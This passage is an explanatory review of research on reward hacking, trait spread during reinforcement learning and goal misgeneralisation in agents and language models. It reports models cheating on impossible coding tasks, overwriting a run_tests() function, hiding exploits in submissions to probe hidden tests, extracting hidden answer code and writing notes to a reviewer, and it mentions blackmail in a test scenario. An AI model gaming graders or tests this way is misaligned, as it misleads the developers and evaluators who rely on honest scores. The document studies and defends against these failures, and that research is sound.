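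More recent models still cheat on such tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when instructed not to. Such an instruction doesn't always help. According to the same notes, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated on 24 per cent of impossible tasks in a graphical interface with a neutral prompt, and on 31.6 per cent with a prompt against hacking.

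An impossible task can't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists. It may also measure something other than cheating. *Steering RL Training*, which built a different kind of test bed, avoids incorrect tests because they may confuse a model about which instruction to follow.

### Leaving a shortcut in view

Planted shortcuts avoid this confusion because the task can still be solved honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes adding a known exploit to an ordinary task and automatically recording whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for command-line tasks by leaving the solution or the held-out tests in a folder the agent can open, as if by accident.

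Every alarm corresponds to a real access to the folder, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions from its text. But an agent that cheats by any other route counts as honest, so the recorded rate is a lower bound on the true rate of cheating. During training, developers could mix a few such tasks into their regular evaluations. The research group EleutherAI calls these tasks "canaries" in *Investigating reward hacking* and treats their effectiveness as an open question.

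### Attacking the grader before training

Developers can also look for exploits before the agent finds them. Rajan took 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked one language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the task. OpenAI's review of this benchmark concentrated on tests that reject correct patches, while Rajan measured the opposite error, tests that accept incorrect ones. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs.

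Claude Sonnet 4, as the attacker, found a working exploit for 22.4 per cent of the problems, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs. The result depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a failed attack doesn't show that a grader is safe. The problems were the first in the dataset and came from only two software projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

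A search can also produce false exploits. When Rajan withheld the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31 per cent of its passing "exploits" were that fix. Even a real difference in behaviour may be harmless. Only 21.8 per cent of the problems had an exploit by Sonnet 5.5 that gave a different result on an input mentioned in the bug report.

Rajan applied the same comparison to 873 runs from the training data of an open coding agent. The developers had kept these runs because their patches passed the tests. In 19.4 per cent of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the task described. A language model reviewed these differences and classified many as harmless, which put the share of wrong fixes at 6.9 per cent. A second model's review would have put the share at about 10 per cent. No person labelled the cases.

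Repairing a grader is harder than breaking it. A language model wrote tests to block the exploits, but 61.9 per cent of them also rejected the reference fix. A language model acting as judge declared seven hackable problems repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. Alternating attacks and repairs can still help. According to Rajan, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used this method to cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking the graders of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent.

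Some protections don't depend on predicting the exploit. The grader in *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds the agent's program from its source code and runs it under a user account that can't read the expected answers or write the reward. If the build fails or fewer tests run than planned, the reward is zero.

Graders need to be checked even when agents behave well. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks with exploitable shortcuts in the AutoLab benchmark, although several agents had completed such tasks honestly. Another agent might use a shortcut, and training would reward it for doing so.

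### Two open test beds

To study how reward hacking begins, researchers need an environment in which a model learns it during training without being told to. In *Steering RL Training*, the small model Qwen3-4B solves medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. It earns its main reward when its code passes the tests in a function called run_tests(). But an answer can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the original. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can overwrite it.

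The researchers also run the original tests separately to distinguish three outcomes that the reward alone cannot separate. An answer may be correct and leave the tests alone, be correct but also overwrite them, or pass only its own version of the tests, which is the only outcome that counts as reward hacking.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every 200-step training run, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. On evaluation problems, the trained models hacked about 79 per cent of the time and overwrote the tests in another 14 per cent even though their solution was correct. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked. The evaluation drew the function's name from a list of ten similar names, so the models had learnt more than just to write "run_tests".

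The model may have misunderstood what the function was for, so the researchers tried a prompt that explained how the function checks answers and raises an error when one fails. The model still learnt to hack, but its final hacking rate was only about 21 per cent, based on a single run.

EleutherAI's test bed covers a wider range of exploits, with about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. Each type has its own exploitable grader, and there is one secure grader for comparison. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code alters the inputs the grader uses to compute the expected answers. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so a model can in principle work out each exploit.

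EleutherAI first tried to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the training run it plotted, the gap between the exploitable and secure graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable grader missed, an ambiguity that also affects SpecBench.

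The group then trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the 13 remaining types. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 per cent. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. A test that measures only the ability to hack, or only the tendency to hack unprompted, would therefore give a misleading comparison of the two models.

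A Qwen model quickly learnt to hack in the LeetCode environment, but Qwen models barely did so in EleutherAI's set. This is probably because every LeetCode problem has the same loophole, so a trick that works on one works on all of them. In EleutherAI's set, a model that discovers one exploit must still find others, and EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next. For anyone auditing a training set, a single flaw in code shared by many environments may therefore be more dangerous than many unrelated flaws.

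### Three days of discarded training

Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, two months before it froze its training environments. Staff had noticed two habits in the model that they took as signs of reward hacking, but the two habits appear to have had different causes.

Anthropic trained a model with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model developed a habit of earning it by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. Testers might have caught this defect in the reward before training by deliberately adding needless caveats to correct answers and checking whether the honesty reward went up.

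The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic attributes these notes to other environments whose prompts did mention one, but doesn't report whether the notes earned any reward there. The grader on a task without a reviewer may be sound, in which case searching it for exploits would find nothing. A tester would have to read the model's output and notice text that doesn't fit the task.

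Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learnt either habit, and changed the environments to stop it from learning them again. A rollback discards little training only if someone notices the problem early. Anthropic detected an earlier model's tendency to reward hack, that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training. Late detection matters more if reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, as Anthropic's own experiments suggest.

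### One model with three scores

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, which tests AI models' capabilities, estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

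METR had to decide how to score such runs. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester discards those runs and keeps the other six. The same choice produced very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Invented example | METR's estimate | 95 per cent interval |
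|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. This rule can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval.

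METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence the rate of cheating, which agrees with the results of Zhong and colleagues. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, but based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

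## Traits that training spreads without being asked to

Nobody rewarded the coin-game agent for never turning back, but the habit spread because it accompanied success. The same effect occurs in animal breeding. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use his foxes to illustrate trait hitchhiking in language models.

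### From 20 to 36 per cent in two rounds

Suppose the figure in the coin game never turns back in 20 per cent of episodes. It reaches the coin in 75 per cent of these episodes, because they also tend to include well-timed jumps. It reaches the coin in 50 per cent of the other episodes, so its overall success rate is 55 per cent.

Suppose an idealised training algorithm copies episodes in proportion to their reward. Out of 100 episodes, 15 succeed with the habit and 40 without it, so the habit's share after one round is 15/55, or 27.3 per cent. If the two success rates stay the same, the share rises to 36 per cent after a second round and about 94 per cent after ten. Over those ten rounds, the overall success rate climbs from 55 to 73 per cent, so the training curve looks healthy.

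Training produces the same result whether never turning back helps the agent or only occurs alongside good jumps. In the second case, developers could remove the habit from the trained agent without reducing the number of coins it collects.

### The Price equation

The biologist George Price published a general formula for such changes in 1970. Soubki and colleagues derive it again for models in training. Let x be a prompt or starting situation and a the agent's response to it. The *trait score* s(x, a) measures how strongly this pair shows the trait, for example 1 if the figure never turns back and 0 otherwise. T is the average trait score under the current policy. The change in T from one training step to the next is

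ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here ω is a pair's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and Δs is the change in its trait score. E is an average over the old policy's behaviour. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if pairs with high trait scores tend to gain probability. The first term is called *selection* and the second *transmission*.

In biology, ω is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. In the copying example, ω averages 0.75/0.55 = 1.364 for episodes with the habit and 0.5/0.55 = 0.909 for the rest. The average of ω is always 1, so the covariance is 0.2 × 1.364 − 0.2 = 0.073, which is the habit's rise from 20 to 27.3 per cent. Transmission is zero because the update does not change whether a recorded episode contains a backward step.

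The update reweights each pair by ω and changes its s by Δs, so the new average, T, equals E[ω · (s + Δs)]. Subtracting the old average, E[s], leaves (E[ω · s] − E[s]) + E[ω · Δs]. The first part is the covariance of ω and s, because ω averages 1, and the second is the transmission term. This assumes only that the update gives no probability to responses that had none before, so the equation holds for any training method. A close match between its two sides therefore shows that the measurements are accurate, but doesn't show that anyone has understood the training.

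### What takes the place of fitness

In real training, fitness can differ from reward. Fitness is ω, the actual change in probability, and reward affects it only through the update rule. A common update rule for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, is positive for better-than-average answers, and the update makes those answers more probable.

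Such an update moves the probabilities by a small step instead of replacing the whole population. It also changes weights that all responses share, so answers the model never wrote in training can become more or less likely too. The success rates change as the agent learns. Once the agent in the coin game has learnt to jump well in every episode, those without a backward step no longer have an advantage, and selection for the habit stops.

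Another difference, which matters when measuring a trait, is that an update changes the answers but not the mix of prompts. ω therefore averages 1 for each prompt separately, and answers with the trait can become more common only if other answers to the same prompt become less common. Suppose a model adds a cheerful remark to most answers on easy questions and few answers on hard ones, and the remark doesn't affect success on either. Cheerful answers succeed more often across all questions, but this correlation doesn't cause GRPO to spread the remark.

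Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, small enough that they could calculate every quantity exactly. They gave each response a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when this correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. Its frequency could not change if no response had the trait at the start.

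### Copying a user's hint

In their first language-model experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt contained a hint, such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the model agreed with the hint. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10 to 90 per cent, and also trained models without hints. They used three seeds for each condition, for a total of 18 runs of 100 updates each.

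The test of how far the model followed hints used 512 new questions, each with two versions of the prompt that suggested different wrong answers. The score is how often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it, minus how often it gave that answer when the hint suggested the other one. It is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no influence on models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time. This fits selection by success, since a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a random guess among four options. The change calculated from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition, averaged over seeds.

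Unlike a fox's floppy ears, copying hints can itself bring reward. A model that cannot do the sum gets 25 per cent of questions right by guessing and 50 per cent by copying hints that are right half of the time. Copying is therefore a proxy for correctness, even though the reward does not directly target it. The covariance between a trait and reward does not distinguish traits that cause reward from traits that only accompany it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from Redwood Research, offers a causal version of the idea, in which training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The patterns the model already favours also matter. Testers can check whether a trait causes reward by changing only that trait in a recorded answer and recomputing the reward. Removing a cheerful remark should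 leave the reward for a correct sum unchanged, but replacing a copied answer may change it.

### Features inside the network

A trait may not be visible in a model's output. Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 internal features of the model Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it learnt to solve school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 32,768. They scored each answer for a trait by the highest activation the corresponding feature reached while the model wrote the answer.

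Before training, the researchers measured how strongly each feature correlated with correct answers. They chose the five features with the most positive correlations, the five with the most negative, and, as controls, five with correlations near zero. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so the same answer kept the same score throughout training and the transmission term was zero.

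Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the controls mostly stayed near their starting levels. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98, and the slope was 1.02, where 1 means the predicted changes were the right size. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy on its training questions continued to rise well after that. A feature's initial correlation with reward therefore indicated the direction of its change better than how that change unfolded over training.

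In a second version of the experiment, training could change every layer, so the score of a fixed answer could also change. This effect, transmission, was on average 55 per cent as large as the observed change among the five positively correlated features, compared with 2 per cent among the negatively correlated ones. The average activation of feature 27505 fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Selection raised it by about 0.10, because answers that activated the feature became more common, but the feature's activation on any given answer fell by about 0.15. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that training was selecting against this feature.

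The first estimates of these two effects were unreliable because, after three updates, the model's probabilities had changed so much that a few answers dominated the calculation. The 512 samples were equivalent to only 6 to 12 independent ones. The researchers then measured both effects directly on new answers and found the same signs in all three runs. The overall fit also depends heavily on the large changes at the start. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.999 with the first interval included and about 0.90 without it.

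### Pressures from the update rule

The selection term gives the total push on a trait but doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes and quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports that it verified the framework on several models and training pipelines. The researchers want to replace a mostly qualitative argument with measurements that people on different sides can check. If developers know which pressure spreads a misaligned trait, they can change that pressure instead of trying to correct the trait afterwards.

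Some pressures come from the update rule rather than the reward. The original form of GRPO divides an answer's contribution to the update by its length in tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01, and each token of the long one only −0.001. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the rule favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push. On questions that a model usually fails, its answers can therefore grow longer without improving.

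Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and corrected it by removing the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Both conventions for length remain in use. Soubki and colleagues summed over the tokens of an answer in the hint experiment and averaged over them in the experiment with internal features.

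Developers can detect the length bias by recording the average length of right and wrong answers separately at each checkpoint, then repeating the run without the division. Inspecting the reward would not reveal the bias, because all wrong answers score 0 whatever their length.

### Fewer ways to solve a problem

An update rule may also reduce the variety of an agent's behaviour. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied training runs in which accuracy rose for a long time and then abruptly fell. This happened with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either of two penalties for deviating from a reference policy. They attribute the collapses to a loss of distinct reasoning strategies.

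Their definition of a strategy depends on how answers respond to training. For each answer i, let U_i be the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more probable. Reinforcing another answer j by a small step changes the log-probability of answer i by about

η · A_j · (U_i · U_j)

where η is the learning rate, A_j is the advantage of answer j, and the last factor is the dot product of the two directions. If it is positive, reinforcing one answer also makes the other more likely. Two answers belong to the same strategy if their dot product is positive and each has nearly the same relation to all the other answers under examination. The definition doesn't mention methods of solution, but it seems to capture them. When another language model sorted correct answers to mathematics problems by method, answers that used the same method were much more strongly linked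 than answers that used different ones.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of answers, training that keeps its accuracy is very likely to concentrate almost all of the probability for a question on a single strategy. But they also prove that good accuracy across varied questions requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Training therefore reduces the number of strategies until there are too few to maintain that accuracy. In a third theorem, they show that a fixed penalty for straying can't always prevent this, because a large enough difference in reward between the best strategy and the next outweighs the penalty.

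The same theory yields a warning signal that developers can calculate during training:

MEI = ‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²

For each answer in a group, v_i is the direction in which the network's output scores must move to make that answer more probable. The index is about 1 if these directions are unrelated, and 8 if eight answers all have the same direction. The alarm threshold of 1.013 comes from measurements on models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run that Huang and colleagues plotted, the index crossed this threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell. An alarm therefore means that strategies may be merging, but it can't be used to predict when a collapse will come.

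A fall in accuracy may come from lost strategies, but a mismatch between the inference engine and the training program can cause a similar collapse, so a developer should rule that out first. The proposed remedy prompts the model with several methods for each question and stops any one of them from getting too far ahead of the others. It improved results over other training methods by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and up to 11.5 points for Phi models. This is some evidence for preserving variety, but the remedy could help even if lost strategies didn't cause the fall in accuracy.

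### Three tests for a spreading trait

The most direct test is to measure the trait at every checkpoint, using the same held-out prompts and scoring method. With 1,000 answers, a measured rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. This is enough to detect the first round of copying in the coin game, but not a drift of half a percentage point. If a language model does the scoring and developers upgrade it halfway through, it may score identical answers differently, making the trait appear to change when it hasn't.

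A measurement from one training pipeline may not carry over to another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduced a test for models that care about pleasing whatever produces their reward. The researchers took checkpoints from different points in training and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader liked and what another authority, such as users or the law, liked. They then tracked which of the two the model sided with as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small replication for a training course, but it shows why developers need to run the test on their own models.

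Developers can also check for this risk before training starts by sampling answers from the untrained policy and seeing whether those with the trait get more reward. They should compare answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. Soubki and colleagues pooled answers from all questions when they chose their features, so their correlations may partly reflect which questions were easy. *Value Dynamics* also supports measuring early. It tracks a model's values over rounds in which a judge selects among candidate answers. Two measurements from the first round, the spread of the answers and the correlation between the value and the judge's preferences, predicted where the value ended up.

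An early correlation can still mislead. A trait absent from the first samples has no correlation to measure, and the update rule can favour a trait that the reward does not. Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way of accounting for changes, not of forecasting them, because calculating ω requires the policy after the update.

Predicting side effects from theory alone is harder still. Researchers trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, using example answers instead of rewards, and measured the effect on the other tendencies. They invited outsiders to predict the results. megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* that the best entry's rank correlation with the results was 0.36 or 0.30, depending on how the scorer treated blank predictions. The highest achievable score was about 0.85.

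To find out what causes a trait to spread, developers have to compare runs that differ in a single pressure. The hint experiment is a good example. Within each seed, every condition used the same arithmetic questions in the same order. Only the hints changed, so their accuracy must have caused the difference. Developers also need several seeds, because the seed alone can change what an agent learns.

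Such comparisons should include training before reinforcement learning. Developers often first train a model on example answers written by another model, its teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two odd traits of Google's Gemini largely to such a teacher: confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, taking the answers from a different teacher removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Developers who measured only the finished model might have blamed the reward for a trait the model already had. Measuring the model at the first checkpoint of reinforcement learning guards against this mistake.

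Once developers have identified a harmful trait, they could reduce the reward in proportion to the trait's score. Soubki and colleagues suggest this penalty but did not test it. The penalty would also put new pressure on the model, which might learn to keep the trait while avoiding detection by the scorer.

### Traits without a name

All of these tests need a trait score, so somebody has to think of the trait first. OpenAI could have counted mentions of goblins at every checkpoint, but had no reason to before users complained about the model's manner. A list of traits to monitor will mostly contain faults that developers have already seen or imagined.

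The sparse autoencoder partly avoids this problem, because it lets researchers rank tens of thousands of features by their correlation with reward without describing any of them. Searching so many features will turn up some correlations by chance, so Soubki and colleagues kept a feature only if its correlation had the same sign on a second set of 150 questions. But they did not work out what their 15 features represent, and a developer who learns that feature 30882 is rising still has to find out whether it matters. The strategies of Huang and colleagues also avoid the need for descriptions at the start, because they group answers by their response to training, but someone still has to work out what the answers in each group have in common.

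The available words may also group behaviours wrongly. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that the usual terms for describing language models are probably poor, and that better ones might follow how training works. He proposes describing a model through computations that influence its actions in particular contexts. "Sycophancy", for instance, might cover several such computations, some of which spread during training while others die out. Their average could stay the same at every checkpoint while the model's behaviour changed considerably.

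## Changed environments that separate the intended goal from its proxies

Testers can measure a trait at every checkpoint only if the trait is visible in training. A proxy goal is not visible there, so they have to change the environment, for instance by moving the coin away from the end wall.

Testers first list the features that went together with reward in training, such as the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of a game level. They then build test environments where following each feature leads the agent to a different place. They also check that the agent is still competent there, because if it keeps falling into pits, they can infer little about its goal from its path. Finally, they run many episodes and record which feature the agent follows.

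Testers also need a rule for what counts as failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' criterion for goal misgeneralisation defines goal-directedness formally but leaves open how low the reward must be. An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so a tester needs to know how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues estimated this in CoinRun by calculating how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

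### Coins, cheese and keys

The CoinRun experiment dates from 2021. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a blog post that accompanied an early version of the paper, described it along with two maze experiments and a game with keys and chests, and presented them as the first empirical demonstrations of the problem.

The researchers also trained CoinRun agents on levels in which the coin was sometimes placed at random. Random placement in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin in testing, and more randomness reduced it further. A reader of the post, adamShimi, estimated the first reduction at about a factor of three. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins grew, and guessed that an agent trained on a few such levels learns that running right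 is not enough before it learns anything better. Testers should therefore count deaths and stuck agents as well as missed coins, since an agent that dies early has no chance to run past the coin.

Moving the coin shows that the agent doesn't reliably seek it, but doesn't show what the agent seeks instead. The agent might have learned to run right or to run to the end wall. To separate these two proxies, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which favours running right as the learned goal.

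The network that chose these actions also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. The two outputs had therefore learnt different proxies from the same rewards.

In the first maze experiment, a mouse learnt to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did in fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Agents can therefore learn to rely on a proxy even when it doesn't perfectly match the goal during training.

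In the game with keys and chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

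In the second maze experiment, an agent that had learnt to reach a yellow line could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 episodes, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

### Invisible lines and rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in that test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20 per cent of the time. An agent might therefore have gone to the gem because it could not see the line.

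They redrew the objects and used small mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. These changes also cut the time to train one agent on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes, which made it practical to train over 1,000 agents. Their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility did not fully explain the preference.

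An agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so the success rate is a poor measure of competence. The researchers instead measured the average number of steps, which was 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They also found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80 per cent of episodes as a full preference for it.

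The later experiments, in which the preference changed with the seed, led to the explanation based on colour channels. One clue was that some agents that had learnt to reach a yellow line lost competence when they met a blue one, as one would expect if they had been detecting the line through the red or green channel, where a blue line does not show up.

Only one of the 512 agents preferred a white gem, so a thorough test might need a large number of agents. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, ten runs have only a 2 per cent chance of producing one, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 1,500. The true frequency is very uncertain, because the estimate comes from a single agent.

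### Easier versions of Atari games

If an agent's score falls in a changed environment, the new task may simply be harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) by making games easier. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in the memory of Atari games while they run. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it can stop all the cars. In Frostbite, it can line up the ice floes and stop them from moving.

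The clearest example comes from the table-tennis game Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This did not make the ball harder to return, but agents' scores fell because they had learnt to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle.

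The researchers tested many kinds of agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, and all of them did much worse overall than on the originals. They compared six standard algorithms with human players on one variation of each of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels still performed well when colours changed, but most rule changes caused large drops in their performance.

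About 130 people also practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. They scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, so it is doubtful that those two variations were simplifications. The comparison favours the human players because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the changed version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

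Delfosse and colleagues describe the agents' policies as misaligned, but the Pong agent may still be trying to return the ball and no longer be able to locate it, which would be a capability failure. HackAtari works well for showing that an agent depends on a feature it should not need. To find out whether the agent has the wrong goal, a tester must also look at what it does instead of the intended task.

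### Preferences among 24 objects

Brown and Young studied what agents pursue when their training goal is absent. Their agents learnt in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Reaching the goal object earned the agent 1 point, every other step lost it 0.1, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The goal objects came in 12 combinations of three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

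They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy further on one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents trained in two stages. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each occupy a single colour channel, so blue would have mirrored red. The main analysis covers the 12 original agents and the 96 further-trained copies, 108 in total.

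The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. This gave four colours and six shapes, which make 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither.

To see whether these choices formed a consistent pattern, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V(A) and V(B), the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

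P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 241 points gives 80 per cent. For each agent, the researchers fitted the 24 scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions picked the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Circular preferences (cross over ring, ring over plus, plus over cross) would not fit such a scale, so the high accuracy suggests that the agents' preferences were largely consistent.

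On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour. Of all the features, the cross had the most influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. But the relative influence of shape and colour also depended on the training goal. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Such agents therefore don't follow colour or shape as a general rule. The yellow gem experiment had suggested that they follow colour, but it used different objects, colours and networks.

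Agents retained preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

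The training curves of some agents contained a hint of this. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it did not drop at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent was already pursuing. A developer who sees no drop may conclude that the agent adapted quickly, when it only carried on as before.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

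Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, called latent weights, and simulates how training would change them.

The value of an object is

V = φ · (S w)

Here φ is a list of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for the two features the object has and a 0 for the others. The ten latent weights form the list w. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature. It also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another, an effect Brown and Young had observed in their agents.

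If a maze contains objects A and B, the predicted probability that the agent reaches A first is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object. The simulation then imitates a training stage by adjusting w in 100 steps to increase

J = P + τ · h(P)

where P is the probability of reaching the goal object when it is alone in the maze. The entropy h(P) is greatest when P is one half, so the second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The goal's value settles at 1/τ. A second stage starts from the weights that the first one left behind.

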